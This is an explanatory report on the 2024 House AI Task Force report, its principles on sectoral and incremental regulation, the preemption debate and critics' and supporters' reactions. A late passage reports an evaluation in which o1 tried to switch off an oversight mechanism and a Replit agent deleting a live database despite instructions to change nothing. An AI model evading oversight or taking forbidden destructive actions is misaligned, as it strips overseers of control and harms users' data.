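# The House AI Task Force Report of December 2024 and How It Was Received

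## What the task force was and what its report recommends

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats from the US House of Representatives who spent most of 2024 working out how Congress should approach AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was its chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was its co-chair. Its report came out on 17 December 2024. The members advised Congress to leave most AI questions to the agencies that already oversee each field, such as health or finance, and to legislate in small steps. They proposed no general AI statute or AI agency, and they took no position on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

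Congress had passed no general AI law by the time the task force finished its work. Meanwhile, President Biden had signed a long executive order on AI in October 2023, the European Union's AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, and state legislators were filing hundreds of AI bills. In the Senate, a bipartisan group under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had published its own AI roadmap in May 2024. The Computing Research Association compared the House report with the Senate roadmap in *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) and welcomed the emphasis on research in both.

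### How the task force came about and worked

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force in February 2024. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries, in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), described its assignment as exploring how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI innovation "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate" against current and emerging threats. That wording allowed each party to emphasize a different part of the assignment. On the day the report was published, Johnson spoke of leadership, adoption and benefits and did not use the word "guardrails", while Jeffries said that Congress must put guardrails in place against bad actors.

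Each leader appointed twelve members, and the 24 together sat on twenty House committees. Bills on medical AI and automated lending go to different committees, and each committee protects its jurisdiction, so a plan for AI as a whole needed people from many of them. Some members knew the subject well: Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, Lieu studied computer science, and Bill Foster of Illinois was a physicist before entering politics. Seven members came from California, home to much of the industry. Politically, the members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to Michael Cloud and Eric Burlison of the conservative House Freedom Caucus.

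Republicans held the House majority, but neither party could outvote the other on the task force. The report therefore contains roughly what both sides could accept, and its omissions may reflect disagreement between them. Lieu made a milder version of this point when the report was published, saying that finding consensus across party lines "is not easy", especially on something so far-reaching.

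The members held hearings and roundtables and heard from more than a hundred experts, including business leaders, officials, engineers, academics and lawyers. They also consulted the committees with jurisdiction over each subject. The task force could not send bills to the House floor because only the standing committees had that power.

### The report's form, and why the numbers differ

The report has fifteen chapters. Ten cover policy questions that affect the whole economy: government use of AI, federal preemption of state law, data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and the workforce, intellectual property, content authenticity, and open and closed systems (whether developers release their models for anyone to download). The other five each cover a single field: energy and data centres, small business, agriculture, healthcare, and financial services.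 Each chapter gives background, then findings, then recommendations to Congress.

Published accounts of the report differ on its length and on the number of recommendations. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives 273 pages, while *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) gives 253. The difference is probably the front matter, which is left out if one goes by the last printed page number instead of the length of the file. The report itself gives two totals for its recommendations, 85 in the opening letter by Obernolte and Lieu and 89 in the introduction a few pages later. The law firm Steptoe uses 85 in its *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*, and Iyer and Hendrix use 89. Everyone agrees on 66 findings, so either total fits the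 "more than 150" findings and recommendations in Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024).

The recommendations vary widely in how demanding they are. The task force wants agencies to notify people when AI plays a part in a government function. It wants the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure to bear most of its cost, a pointed recommendation at a time when data centres were driving up demand. It calls for privacy laws that apply generally rather than to one technology, and for work on standards of liability in healthcare. In finance, it favours regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. Many of the other recommendations ask Congress to "support", "encourage" or "explore" something, which would leave a committee to decide nearly everything about the bill.

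### The novelty test

Seven principles stand ahead of the chapters, and they explain more about the task force's outlook than any single recommendation does. The first has the title "Identify AI Issue Novelty". A lawmaker who meets a problem involving AI should begin by asking which of three descriptions fits it:

- The problem is new, because it comes from capabilities that did not exist before AI.
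- The problem is old, but AI has changed it significantly.
- The problem is old, and AI has left it much as it was.

Congress's next step depends on the answer. If AI has left a problem unchanged, existing law already covers it, and a separate AI law would only duplicate it, which is what the task force most wanted to avoid. If AI has changed the problem, Congress should find where existing law no longer applies and amend it there. Congress may need to write a new law only if the problem is new.

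The test is sensible. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new law, who must first show that existing laws fall short. But it leaves the hardest judgement open, because the task force set no threshold for a "significant" change. Two members of Congress could apply the test in good faith to telephone fraud and disagree about whether it calls for a bill. One might conclude that AI changes nothing, because lying to people for money has long been a crime. The other might conclude that AI changes a great deal, because a program that clones a grandchild's voice from a few seconds of audio makes the lie easier to tell and much more convincing.

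### Sectoral regulation, small steps and the other principles

The test relies on another of the principles, sectoral regulation, which leaves AI to the agencies that already oversee each field. The task force reasons that the harm an AI system can do depends on where people use it. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could kill someone in a radiology department, and the Food and Drug Administration knows more about radiology than a new AI agency would. By late 2024 the FDA had authorised about a thousand medical devices that use AI, under laws that predate them. The European Union instead wrote one law for all fields, with stricter duties for riskier uses.

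Sectoral regulation has two drawbacks. The first is that agencies need people who understand the technology, and several of the report's recommendations aim to help agencies get them. The second, which is harder to fix with money, is that a general-purpose model that both writes code and gives medical advice doesn't belong to any sector, so its developer may not answer to any particular agency.

The report also recommends an incremental approach. Because nobody can be sure how fast AI will advance or how it will affect each industry, the members thought it unrealistic to expect one statute to be enough, and they advised Congress to pass narrow laws and revise them as it learns. "We don't know what we don't know," Lieu said in the statement that Jeffries' office published. That was a fair description of the state of knowledge in 2024, but the plan assumes that Congress will revisit its laws,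 and in technology policy it often has not. Congress has debated a general privacy law for more than two decades without passing one, and Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post, remains much as Congress wrote it.

The remaining four principles are broader and caused less argument. Congress should promote AI innovation so that the United States keeps its lead. It should protect Americans against AI's risks and harms, whether accidental or malicious. It should equip the government to use AI well, which would also build public trust. And it should keep humans at the centre of AI policy, which the task force took to mean designing systems with human values in mind and considering workers whose jobs AI will change. Hardly anyone in Congress would vote against these principles as stated, but they can conflict, and the task force didn't say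 which should take priority when innovation conflicts with protection.

### A hiring tool under the test

Suppose a retailer buys software that scores job applications and passes the top tenth to a manager, and the software rejects some groups of people far more often than others. Which regulator should act, and does Congress need to do anything?

Federal law has forbidden job discrimination by race and sex since 1964 and by age since 1967, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces those laws. Whether AI has changed the problem depends on how the software came to discriminate. If someone typed in an age limit, it has not. The EEOC brought such a case under existing law in 2022 against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 the next year.

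Suppose instead that the software learned its scoring from records of past hires and marks women down because the retailer used to hire few of them. No one chose that result, and perhaps no one at the retailer can explain it. A hiring practice that disproportionately screens out one sex can still be illegal without any intent to discriminate, unless the employer shows that the job requires it. AI makes the violation harder to prove, because the applicant sees only a rejection. It also makes it harder to decide whom to hold responsible, because the retailer can blame the vendor, which is not the employer. Courts were already considering that second problem. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, to proceed with a suit against the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

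Under the task force's scheme, this is an old problem that AI has changed. The EEOC remains the regulator, and Congress asks what it lacks, which might be staff to test a scoring model or a clear way to get the vendor's data. The civil rights chapter likewise recommends giving sectoral regulators the tools and expertise for AI, keeping people involved in highly consequential decisions, and being more transparent with the people those decisions affect. The Federal Trade Commission has a smaller role. It could pursue the vendor for deception if the vendor advertised its product as free of bias and knew otherwise.

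The example also shows that relying on existing regulators makes enforcement depend on their willingness to act, which can change from year to year. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to cases about unintentional discrimination, the kind that a self-taught hiring tool is likely to produce. Applicants can still sue on their own.

### The terms of the argument

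In May 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies that use AI in hiring and other consequential decisions to check their systems for discrimination. Someone who thinks the EEOC's oversight is enough may want Congress to override it. Most of the terms used in the dispute over the report relate to whether Congress should override state laws like this one.

*Federal preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can state it in a statute, or courts can infer it, for instance where nobody could obey both laws at once. A federal *floor*, such as the federal minimum wage, lets states set stricter rules, while a federal *ceiling*, such as the one for many medical devices, forbids them to. People who want a ceiling for AI usually complain of a *patchwork*, by which they mean many differing state laws that bind the same companies.

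A *learning-period moratorium* is a temporary ban on state regulation while someone gathers information, with or without federal rules in the meantime. Congress did something similar in 1998, when it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years and set up a commission to study the subject. It renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

*Ex-post regulation* acts on harms after they occur, as in the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, rather than requiring precautions such as testing the software before release. The distinction matters most for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and for *catastrophic risk*, the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, for example from weapons made with AI help or AI systems that escape human control. The task force briefly discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats,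 but most of its examples are more like the hiring tool.

### What the report could do

The report was not binding. It changed no statute and gave no agency new power, and the task force's 24 members were free to vote against their own recommendations. In a passage that the Computing Research Association highlighted in its notice, the task force described the report as "certainly not the final word on AI issues for Congress" and as a tool for finding and judging proposals. Lieu called it "only the first step". Obernolte described it more ambitiously, as a roadmap for Congress to follow.

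The report could give later lawmakers a text to cite that both parties had signed, but its timing made even that uncertain. Bloomberg Government noted on the day of publication that Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House. The new Congress met seventeen days later, and every bill still pending from the old one expired. Two task force members, Anna Eshoo and Michelle Steel, left the House at the same time. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI that day.

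## The criticism that the report neglected catastrophic risk and binding safeguards

The sharpest criticism of the task force came from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation that campaigned for laws against catastrophic risk. The center also called the report a landmark and gave Obernolte and Lieu credit for it. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, approved of the recommendations to invest more in AI standards, evaluations and research. He was also pleased that the novelty test allows for problems that did not exist before AI, but he had "serious reservations" about how little use the members made of that allowance.

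### The Center's case

Green-Lowe pointed out that the word "catastrophic" appears only once in the report's 273 pages, in a footnote. He argued that the members, in discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, assumed AI would never be able to coach a terrorist group or a rogue state through building such a weapon, and that they did not discuss AI agents escaping human control at all. He also complained that the members conceded in their introduction that some threats may need new regulatory frameworks, but wrote too little in the chapters about how or when Congress would create them.

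That last complaint matters most, because the incremental approach relies on Congress correcting its laws after something goes wrong. This is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, since rejected applicants can sue and the next version can be better. It is a poor method for a harm that could kill thousands of people before anyone has learned from it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, had already argued for acting early, as Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported. He wrote that AI advances faster than Congress legislates, that nobody can predict well what a new system will be able to do, and that models spread quickly once they exist, so regulation would almost certainly come too late if lawmakers waited for concrete harms.

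The Center wanted a new federal agency, a Frontier AI Administration, with the power to issue regulations. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* gives a shorter list of priorities that the Center thought both parties could support: safety preparedness, cybersecurity and whistleblower protection. It also complains that Congress had written two reports but lacked the political will to act on them. Green-Lowe took this criticism to a wider audience in a January 2025 op-ed in The Hill. The Center for AI Policy's summary of the op-ed, *Hill Op-Ed* (2025), repeats the word count and calls for decisive action after two years of deliberation.

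Nine days later, the Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025) called for the deliberation to continue. The two demands are slightly at odds, but a small lobby with few votes behind it has good reason to preserve a bipartisan forum.

The task force can't have left out catastrophic risk through ignorance, because some of its members had already raised the subject. Lieu had signed the open letter of May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2024 he told Roll Call that he was still concerned, and that he and his colleagues were looking at whether AI might give out instructions for a better chemical or biological weapon, but were "still gathering data". He and Sara Jacobs, another member of the task force, had also sought a provision in the annual defence bill to keep a human in any decision to launch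 a nuclear weapon.

The members also had proposals to borrow from. In August 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed that developers of advanced models register with a federal agency, which would audit and license the models. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of only the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The task force endorsed neither plan. Perhaps most members thought the danger was remote or could not agree on a remedy. Lieu himself had said that prevention "can get very complicated".

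### How the charges hold up

Green-Lowe's word count is weaker evidence than he suggested, because legislators can address mass-casualty weapons without using the word he counted, and his own criticism on CBRN threats concedes that the members discussed them. The count does reflect how little emphasis the report gave catastrophic risk, which has no chapter, although agriculture and small business each have one. The Senate had done much the same. Roll Call found a single mention of existential risk in Schumer's roadmap and its accompanying material.

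The charge about weapons is partly right. In the chapter on open and closed systems, the members found little evidence so far for restricting open models, and they advised Congress to concentrate on demonstrable harms. But they also wanted to know more. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in a statement that Iyer and Hendrix collected, read the report as a call to better understand when AI really does endanger national security and safety. Green-Lowe's "never" is too strong, because asking for more study does not assume that the answer will always be reassuring. A fairer complaint is that the members made no plan for what to do if the danger proved real. They did not propose a test result that would oblige anyone to act, or an agency that could order a developer to hold a model back.

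Green-Lowe was worried that AI models could coach people trying to make such weapons. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and much of what a chatbot could explain is already in libraries, which is a reasonable argument for staying calm. But a good enough model might also look at a failed experiment and suggest what to change, which a textbook cannot do. The problem is worse for open models, because users can strip out the safeguards and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

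Green-Lowe's charge about agents escaping human control is harder to answer. The national security chapter discusses human control of autonomous weapons, where the members wanted Congress to keep overseeing the Pentagon's policies. That discussion concerns how much a commander may delegate to a machine. Green-Lowe meant a system that acts against the wishes of the people running it, which could happen in an ordinary software company. The task force's supporters did not cite a passage on the subject, and they tended to treat the report's limited attention to such scenarios as a merit.

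The task force had most to offer on evaluations and standards, where it called for more research into how to test AI systems and for technical standards written with industry. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, agreed with the task force that current testing often lacks rigour and relies on "vibes". The Center also liked this part, with good reason, since regulators cannot enforce limits on dangerous capabilities that nobody can measure.

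Still, companies are free to ignore a voluntary standard. Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order five weeks after the task force report was published, and the report had not recommended a statute to preserve this requirement.

### The critics who wanted rules for present harms

Most of the organisations that found the report too weak were concerned about dangers other than catastrophic risk. None of the fifteen reactions Iyer and Hendrix collected, as printed, argues that the report neglected catastrophic risk. The Center's entry ends before its reservations, so a reader of the collection would think Green-Lowe was satisfied with the report.

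Common Sense Media, which advocates for children's safety in media and technology, came closest to the Center's reasoning. Amina Fazlullah, its head of tech policy advocacy, objected to the "ex-post, sector-based approach" because it lets preventable harm happen first. She wanted Congress to require transparency and safety by design, with developers building protections in from the start. She pointed to social media, where lawmakers chose to wait more than twenty years ago and children are living with the results. Yaron Litwin of Canopy, which makes a parental-control app, made a similar complaint in Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence*. He wanted faster and stronger protections and thought the report looked "more business-friendly than not".

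The civil-rights groups wanted a specific bill. Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, said that legislation such as the AI Civil Rights Act should follow immediately. His colleague Alex Ault warned Congress against signing "blank checks" for AI development while Black people and other communities of colour are harmed. The Act would require independent audits of algorithms that make consequential decisions. Under such a law, the vendor of the hiring software described earlier would have to check for discrimination before a retailer used the product, instead of waiting for a rejected applicant to sue. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had spoken to the task force, also asked for regular testing, assessments and a ban on biased AI, as well as specific measures against AI-generated disinformation about voting.

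Kate Brennan, associate director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, thought the report described many harms but offered few meaningful policies against them. In her view, it leaned heavily towards faster adoption, even in fields where nobody has shown that large AI systems are much use. She particularly objected to the prominence of national security and energy. She argued that AI was already spreading in defence, power generation and workplaces with little resistance from legislators, and that Congress had that same week passed a defence bill that would speed this up.

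Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, noted that the report put competition policy in an appendix, among subjects for future work. She thought this was strange when a few companies dominate chips, computing power, data and talent. Her colleague Claire Kelloway found the same gap in the agriculture chapter. Kelloway argued that the large agribusinesses hold the data that farm-management software needs and profit if the software tells farmers to buy their products.

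Radsch was harsher still about copyright. The members were content to let the courts decide whether AI companies may train models on other people's work, a conclusion she called "exactly wrong". She pointed out that they had noted the effort of assembling and cleaning training data but not the effort of reporting the news or writing a book. Companies protest that respecting these rights would be very hard at scale, and she replied that food producers once had to work out the calories in everything they sold. The comparison is a little generous to her side, because a food manufacturer knows its ingredients, whereas a developer may have billions of web pages of uncertain ownership. Still, it is a good answer to the suggestion that difficulty alone is an excuse.

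Nearly all these critics also welcomed parts of the report. Wiley thought it was better because the task force had heard from civil society. Fazlullah supported the recommendations on AI literacy and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital-rights group, was encouraged by the attention to human oversight and discrimination, but also asked for mandatory impact assessments before deployment. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser then at the Center for American Progress, saw the report as a roadmap for the next Congress. The critics largely agreed with the task force about the problems but wanted stronger laws to address them.

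They and Green-Lowe both wanted duties that apply before a product reaches the public, but they agreed on little else. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil-rights organisation, wrote that weak data privacy is the real "x-risk", the safety movement's shorthand for existential risk. She feared micro-targeted disinformation and facial recognition at a scale that could undo a free society. The disagreement matters in practice because the remedies hardly overlap. A privacy law would do little about a model that can help someone make a weapon, and an agency for frontier models would not review a crude résumé screener, which can discriminate without advanced AI.

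### Demonstrable and speculative harm

The task force's defenders thought it was right to leave out remote dangers. Chilson praised the members for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative risks and for rejecting "AI doom". He saw the omission as a deliberate rejection, while Green-Lowe saw it as neglect. Neglect seems more likely, given that Lieu was co-chair. The Reason Foundation's *House task force seeks regulations that protect AI innovation* praises the members more carefully, for recognising genuine security concerns and choosing narrow safeguards that leave room for competition.

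The fullest defence is in the Alliance for the Future's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*. The Alliance, which lobbies against restrictions on AI, was thinking of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans against mass-casualty harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after the legislature passed it. The Alliance said that nearly all the bill's critics had complained of a lack of evidence, and it believed Congress had learned from the bill's defeat. The Alliance may be partly right, since two of the task force's Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Ami Bera, had signed a letter asking Newsom for the veto.

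The Alliance's better argument is that rules weigh most on small firms, which cannot spread the expense of compliance, so rules against an imaginary danger would do harm by protecting the largest companies from competition. Its description of SB 1047 as a de facto ban on open-source AI is much less convincing, since the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

The ACLU, otherwise a critic of the report, also supported the "demonstrable" standard. Venzke wanted binding civil-rights legislation but approved of the members' caution about open models, deepfakes and content authentication. The ACLU's reason is evidently that a government that can restrict software or synthetic video because of what it might do can also restrict much lawful speech.

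Venzke's two positions are consistent, and together they show a weakness in the defence. As the ACLU said, algorithmic discrimination was already demonstrable in 2024. If demonstrated harm were enough to bring binding rules, the civil-rights groups should have got the ones they wanted. That standard may explain why the task force held back on frontier models, but not why so many of its recommendations on proven harms are only for Congress to "support" or "explore".

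The members defended their approach as humble. Cassidy Reid, who founded a nonprofit for women in the technology sector, told Fox News that the task force's honesty about how little it knew was "both refreshing and daunting". JD Harriman, a patent lawyer, welcomed the incremental approach and said that over-regulation had stifled other technologies before anyone fully understood them. But not knowing whether next year's model can help make a pathogen is as good a reason to insist that somebody check before its release as it is to avoid writing detailed rules for it.

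Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, told reporters in 2024 that the government should let courts hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause, rather than require licenses. That would work tolerably well for most harms, but liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and no developer could pay for the damage from an epidemic.

### Whether the risks were speculative

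When the task force published its report, AI-assisted mass-casualty weapons were speculative in the sense that the harm had not happened yet, but it was already doubtful that nobody had evidence it could. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though it added that novices would still lack the laboratory skills. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. These judgements about capability came within seven months of the report, from companies with a commercial interest in finding less risk. They support Green-Lowe's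 argument about coaching. They also show that developers took precautions without a statute, which is somewhat reassuring as long as every capable developer does the same.

The evidence on control came first from tests. Twelve days before the task force published its report, OpenAI released results from the evaluator Apollo Research in which the o1 model, given a goal and strong instructions to pursue it, tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in about one run in twenty. Outside the laboratory, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing, and Replit's chief executive apologised. The incident shows that agents can act against plain instructions, the part of Green-Lowe's warning that seemed most far-fetched in 2024. It is far less serious than an AI system permanently escaping human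 control, and it does not prove that one could.

Congress took longer to become alarmed. In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), published in August, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates safety legislation, was still asking for a federal law. A month later, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals after a series of prominent cyber incidents, as concern grew that developers were losing control of frontier models.

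## Praise for the report's restraint and the dispute over state laws

Business groups and free-market think tanks praised the task force for declining to do much of what its critics wanted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, said the findings closely matched its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". It also looked forward to working with the members on their recommendations, which it seems to think include a national privacy law that overrides state ones. Other supporters noticed that the members had not recommended such a law.

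### Why supporters preferred existing regulators

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, argued in *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI* that many of the harms people fear from AI, such as theft by hacking, are already crimes. It said police and regulators therefore need resources more than they need new laws. Like the task force, NetChoice preferred strengthening existing bodies, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to creating an AI agency. The drawback is that dozens of agencies must then compete for the same few engineers.

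In their joint statement, *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision*, Hodan Omaar and Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, praised the report for settling what to regulate, who should do it and how. They thought the members had confined regulation to risks unique to AI and had rightly left it to the sectoral agencies. Their description of the risks covered is slightly inaccurate, since the report's novelty test also lets Congress amend the law where AI has made an old problem significantly worse.

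Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute liked the sectoral approach because AI has many uses and changes quickly. He also pointed out that AI can reduce existing harms, such as fatal errors in diagnosis. If he is right, a rule that delays a good product also harms people, although nobody can identify them. The Reason Foundation added that when regulators try to anticipate every harm, startups can't tell what the rules require.

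Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, made a historical argument when he discussed the report with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier on a Lawfare podcast, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024). He said that in the 1990s the Clinton administration and a Republican Congress regulated the internet lightly while Europe wrote broad rules in advance, and that today 19 of the 25 largest digital companies are American and only one is European. The contrast is real, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to regulation, since American startups also had far more venture capital and a large home market with one language.

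The report's supporters disagreed about how complete it was. Omaar and Castro called it a "clear, actionable blueprint", while NetChoice said it was far from comprehensive. NetChoice saw the main gap in privacy, where the members described the tensions in existing law but did not say how to balance state laws against a federal standard, or how many state laws that standard should override. The members also left this question open for AI as a whole.

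### The preemption chapter

The task force gave a chapter to federal preemption and argued both sides. It supported uniformity on the grounds that a single national rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones, especially for small firms, and that AI products routinely cross state lines. It also argued that state legislatures can often respond to a new harm sooner than Congress, and that state experimentation lets the country compare several approaches before it settles on one.

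The members also discussed a learning-period moratorium, which appeals to a divided Congress because it doesn't require agreement on the right rules first. But they warned that such periods have sometimes "extended indefinitely". One example is the ban on internet access taxes. Another is private spaceflight, where Congress barred federal regulators in 2004 from writing most passenger safety rules for eight years and has since extended that ban to 2028.

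The chapter has five findings:

- Federal preemption of state AI law is complex.
- It has both benefits and drawbacks.
- Congress can let states act subject to a floor or a ceiling.
- Preemption can be multifaceted, so that a statute overrides some kinds of state law and leaves others alone.
- The definitions in a preemption statute must suit its purpose.

The last of these may matter most, though it sounds like a drafting detail. A definition of AI broad enough for a research programme could, in a preemption statute, override state laws on facial recognition or driverless cars that nobody meant to affect.

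There is a single recommendation, that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws that already affect AI across the sectors.

### Opposite lessons from one chapter

Omaar and Castro praised the report for "calling for federal preemption", but it did not call for that. Castro was more careful in a comment that Iyer and Hendrix collected, saying that the report's discussion highlights the benefits of replacing the patchwork of state laws with a national framework. That is accurate but incomplete, because the members also set out the drawbacks.

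Thierer read the chapter more accurately and liked it much less. He told Iyer and Hendrix that the report "completely punts" on state laws, and he described the proposed study to Frazier as "chickening out". He had testified before the task force in favour of a federal ceiling and got what he called a "very icy reception". By his account, Obernolte wanted some form of preemption and Lieu "kind of gets this", but few others were interested. Thierer had read nearly all of the hundred or more AI bills then before Congress and did not recall one that mentioned preemption. His account suggests that the task force took no position because most members did not want the federal ceiling he proposed.

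He was right that the task force avoided the decision on preemption. But he gave it too little credit for its findings on floors, ceilings and definitions, which raise questions that anyone drafting a preemption bill has to answer.

Thierer's larger claim was that the omission could make the rest of the report irrelevant. If Congress holds back but Colorado regulates, a company that operates nationally still has to follow Colorado's rules. Chilson similarly worried about a "growing thicket" of state laws at odds with the task force's approach. The argument holds for the chapters on regulating companies if enough states pass strict laws, but it does not apply to the recommendations on research, the power grid or the government's own use of AI.

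Frazier put the opposing view to Thierer, which the law professor David Rubenstein calls "AI federalism". Under it, states should test ideas first, and Congress should act once it can see which ones work. Thierer replied that digital products cross state borders. He accepted that states have a legitimate interest in applying their existing laws to AI, but objected to states requiring checks before a product is released, which he called a "guilty until proven innocent" model.

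He was less persuasive about the states' other argument, that they must act because Congress won't. Congress has done little since then to prove the states wrong. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

The ACLU and Common Sense Media wanted any federal law to be a floor, setting minimum protections that states could exceed. Cody Venzke of the ACLU argued that overbroad preemption would freeze policy and leave harms unaddressed. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media asked for consistent minimum protections nationwide and support for state efforts. She also accused the task force of favouring a patchwork, by which she seems to have meant the division of AI oversight among federal agencies. The task force's members had listed a federal floor as an option, and neither group claimed that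 they had endorsed it.

### Colorado's law under four regimes

Most people who complained of a patchwork were thinking of Colorado's 2024 law. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law obliged companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, which it called developers and deployers, to take reasonable care, and it called for an impact assessment every year. If the retailer with the hiring software were recruiting in Denver, it would be a deployer, and the vendor that built the software would be a developer.

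Without preemption, the retailer has to assess the software every year for its Colorado jobs and meet whatever other states require. A court could still strike down Colorado's law on other grounds.

If Congress requires an assessment every three years as a floor, applicants in states without an AI law gain some protection and Colorado keeps its annual assessment. The retailer's costs rise slightly, and the differences between states remain. If the federal rule is a ceiling, no state can require assessments more often than every three years, so the rule overrides Colorado's annual requirement. The state's ordinary ban on job discrimination would probably survive, but that depends on the wording. A statute that overrides every state law "relating to" AI might protect employers who use software to discriminate but not those who discriminate without it.

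A moratorium would stop Colorado from enforcing its law for a fixed period. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and this example uses that bill's three-year period. If Congress wrote no rules of its own during those three years, the retailer would not have to complete an assessment, although federal discrimination law would still apply. Afterwards, Colorado's law would take effect again unless Congress renewed the moratorium. Congress would also have to decide whether to cover existing state laws. Its 1998 ban on internet taxes exempted some existing taxes.

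None of this happened, because Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. The state first delayed it from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case against the state, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*).

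Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. The duty of care and the annual assessments are gone. The retailer would still have to tell applicants about the software and keep records, and the attorney general could seek up to $20,000 for each violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says a developer is now liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

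The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but xAI's case could delay it. In early October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the detailed rules on 26 October. Business groups have since asked him to reconsider those rules and complained about the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

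The Colorado law that preemption's supporters most wanted to override fell without any act of Congress. The governor's doubts about the law and a lawsuit backed by the federal government both contributed, but opponents of the next state law may have neither.

### How large the patchwork is

Thierer told Frazier in 2024 that companies faced a patchwork of "700 plus laws". He must have meant bills, since MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counted about 635 AI bills that year, of which 99 became law.

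MultiState has published two counts for 2025. *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, which runs to November, gives 1,136 bills introduced and 136 enacted. Only 26 of those laws put specific duties on private companies. MultiState lists ten of the 26 under developers, which is about 7 per cent of the laws enacted and less than 1 per cent of the bills introduced. One of the ten is an Oregon law that bars software from using the title of nurse. Nearly half of all the enacted laws dealt with deepfakes, and most of those punish people who misuse AI tools. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives later, full-year figures of 1,208 bills introduced, 144 enacted and 28 with duties on companies.

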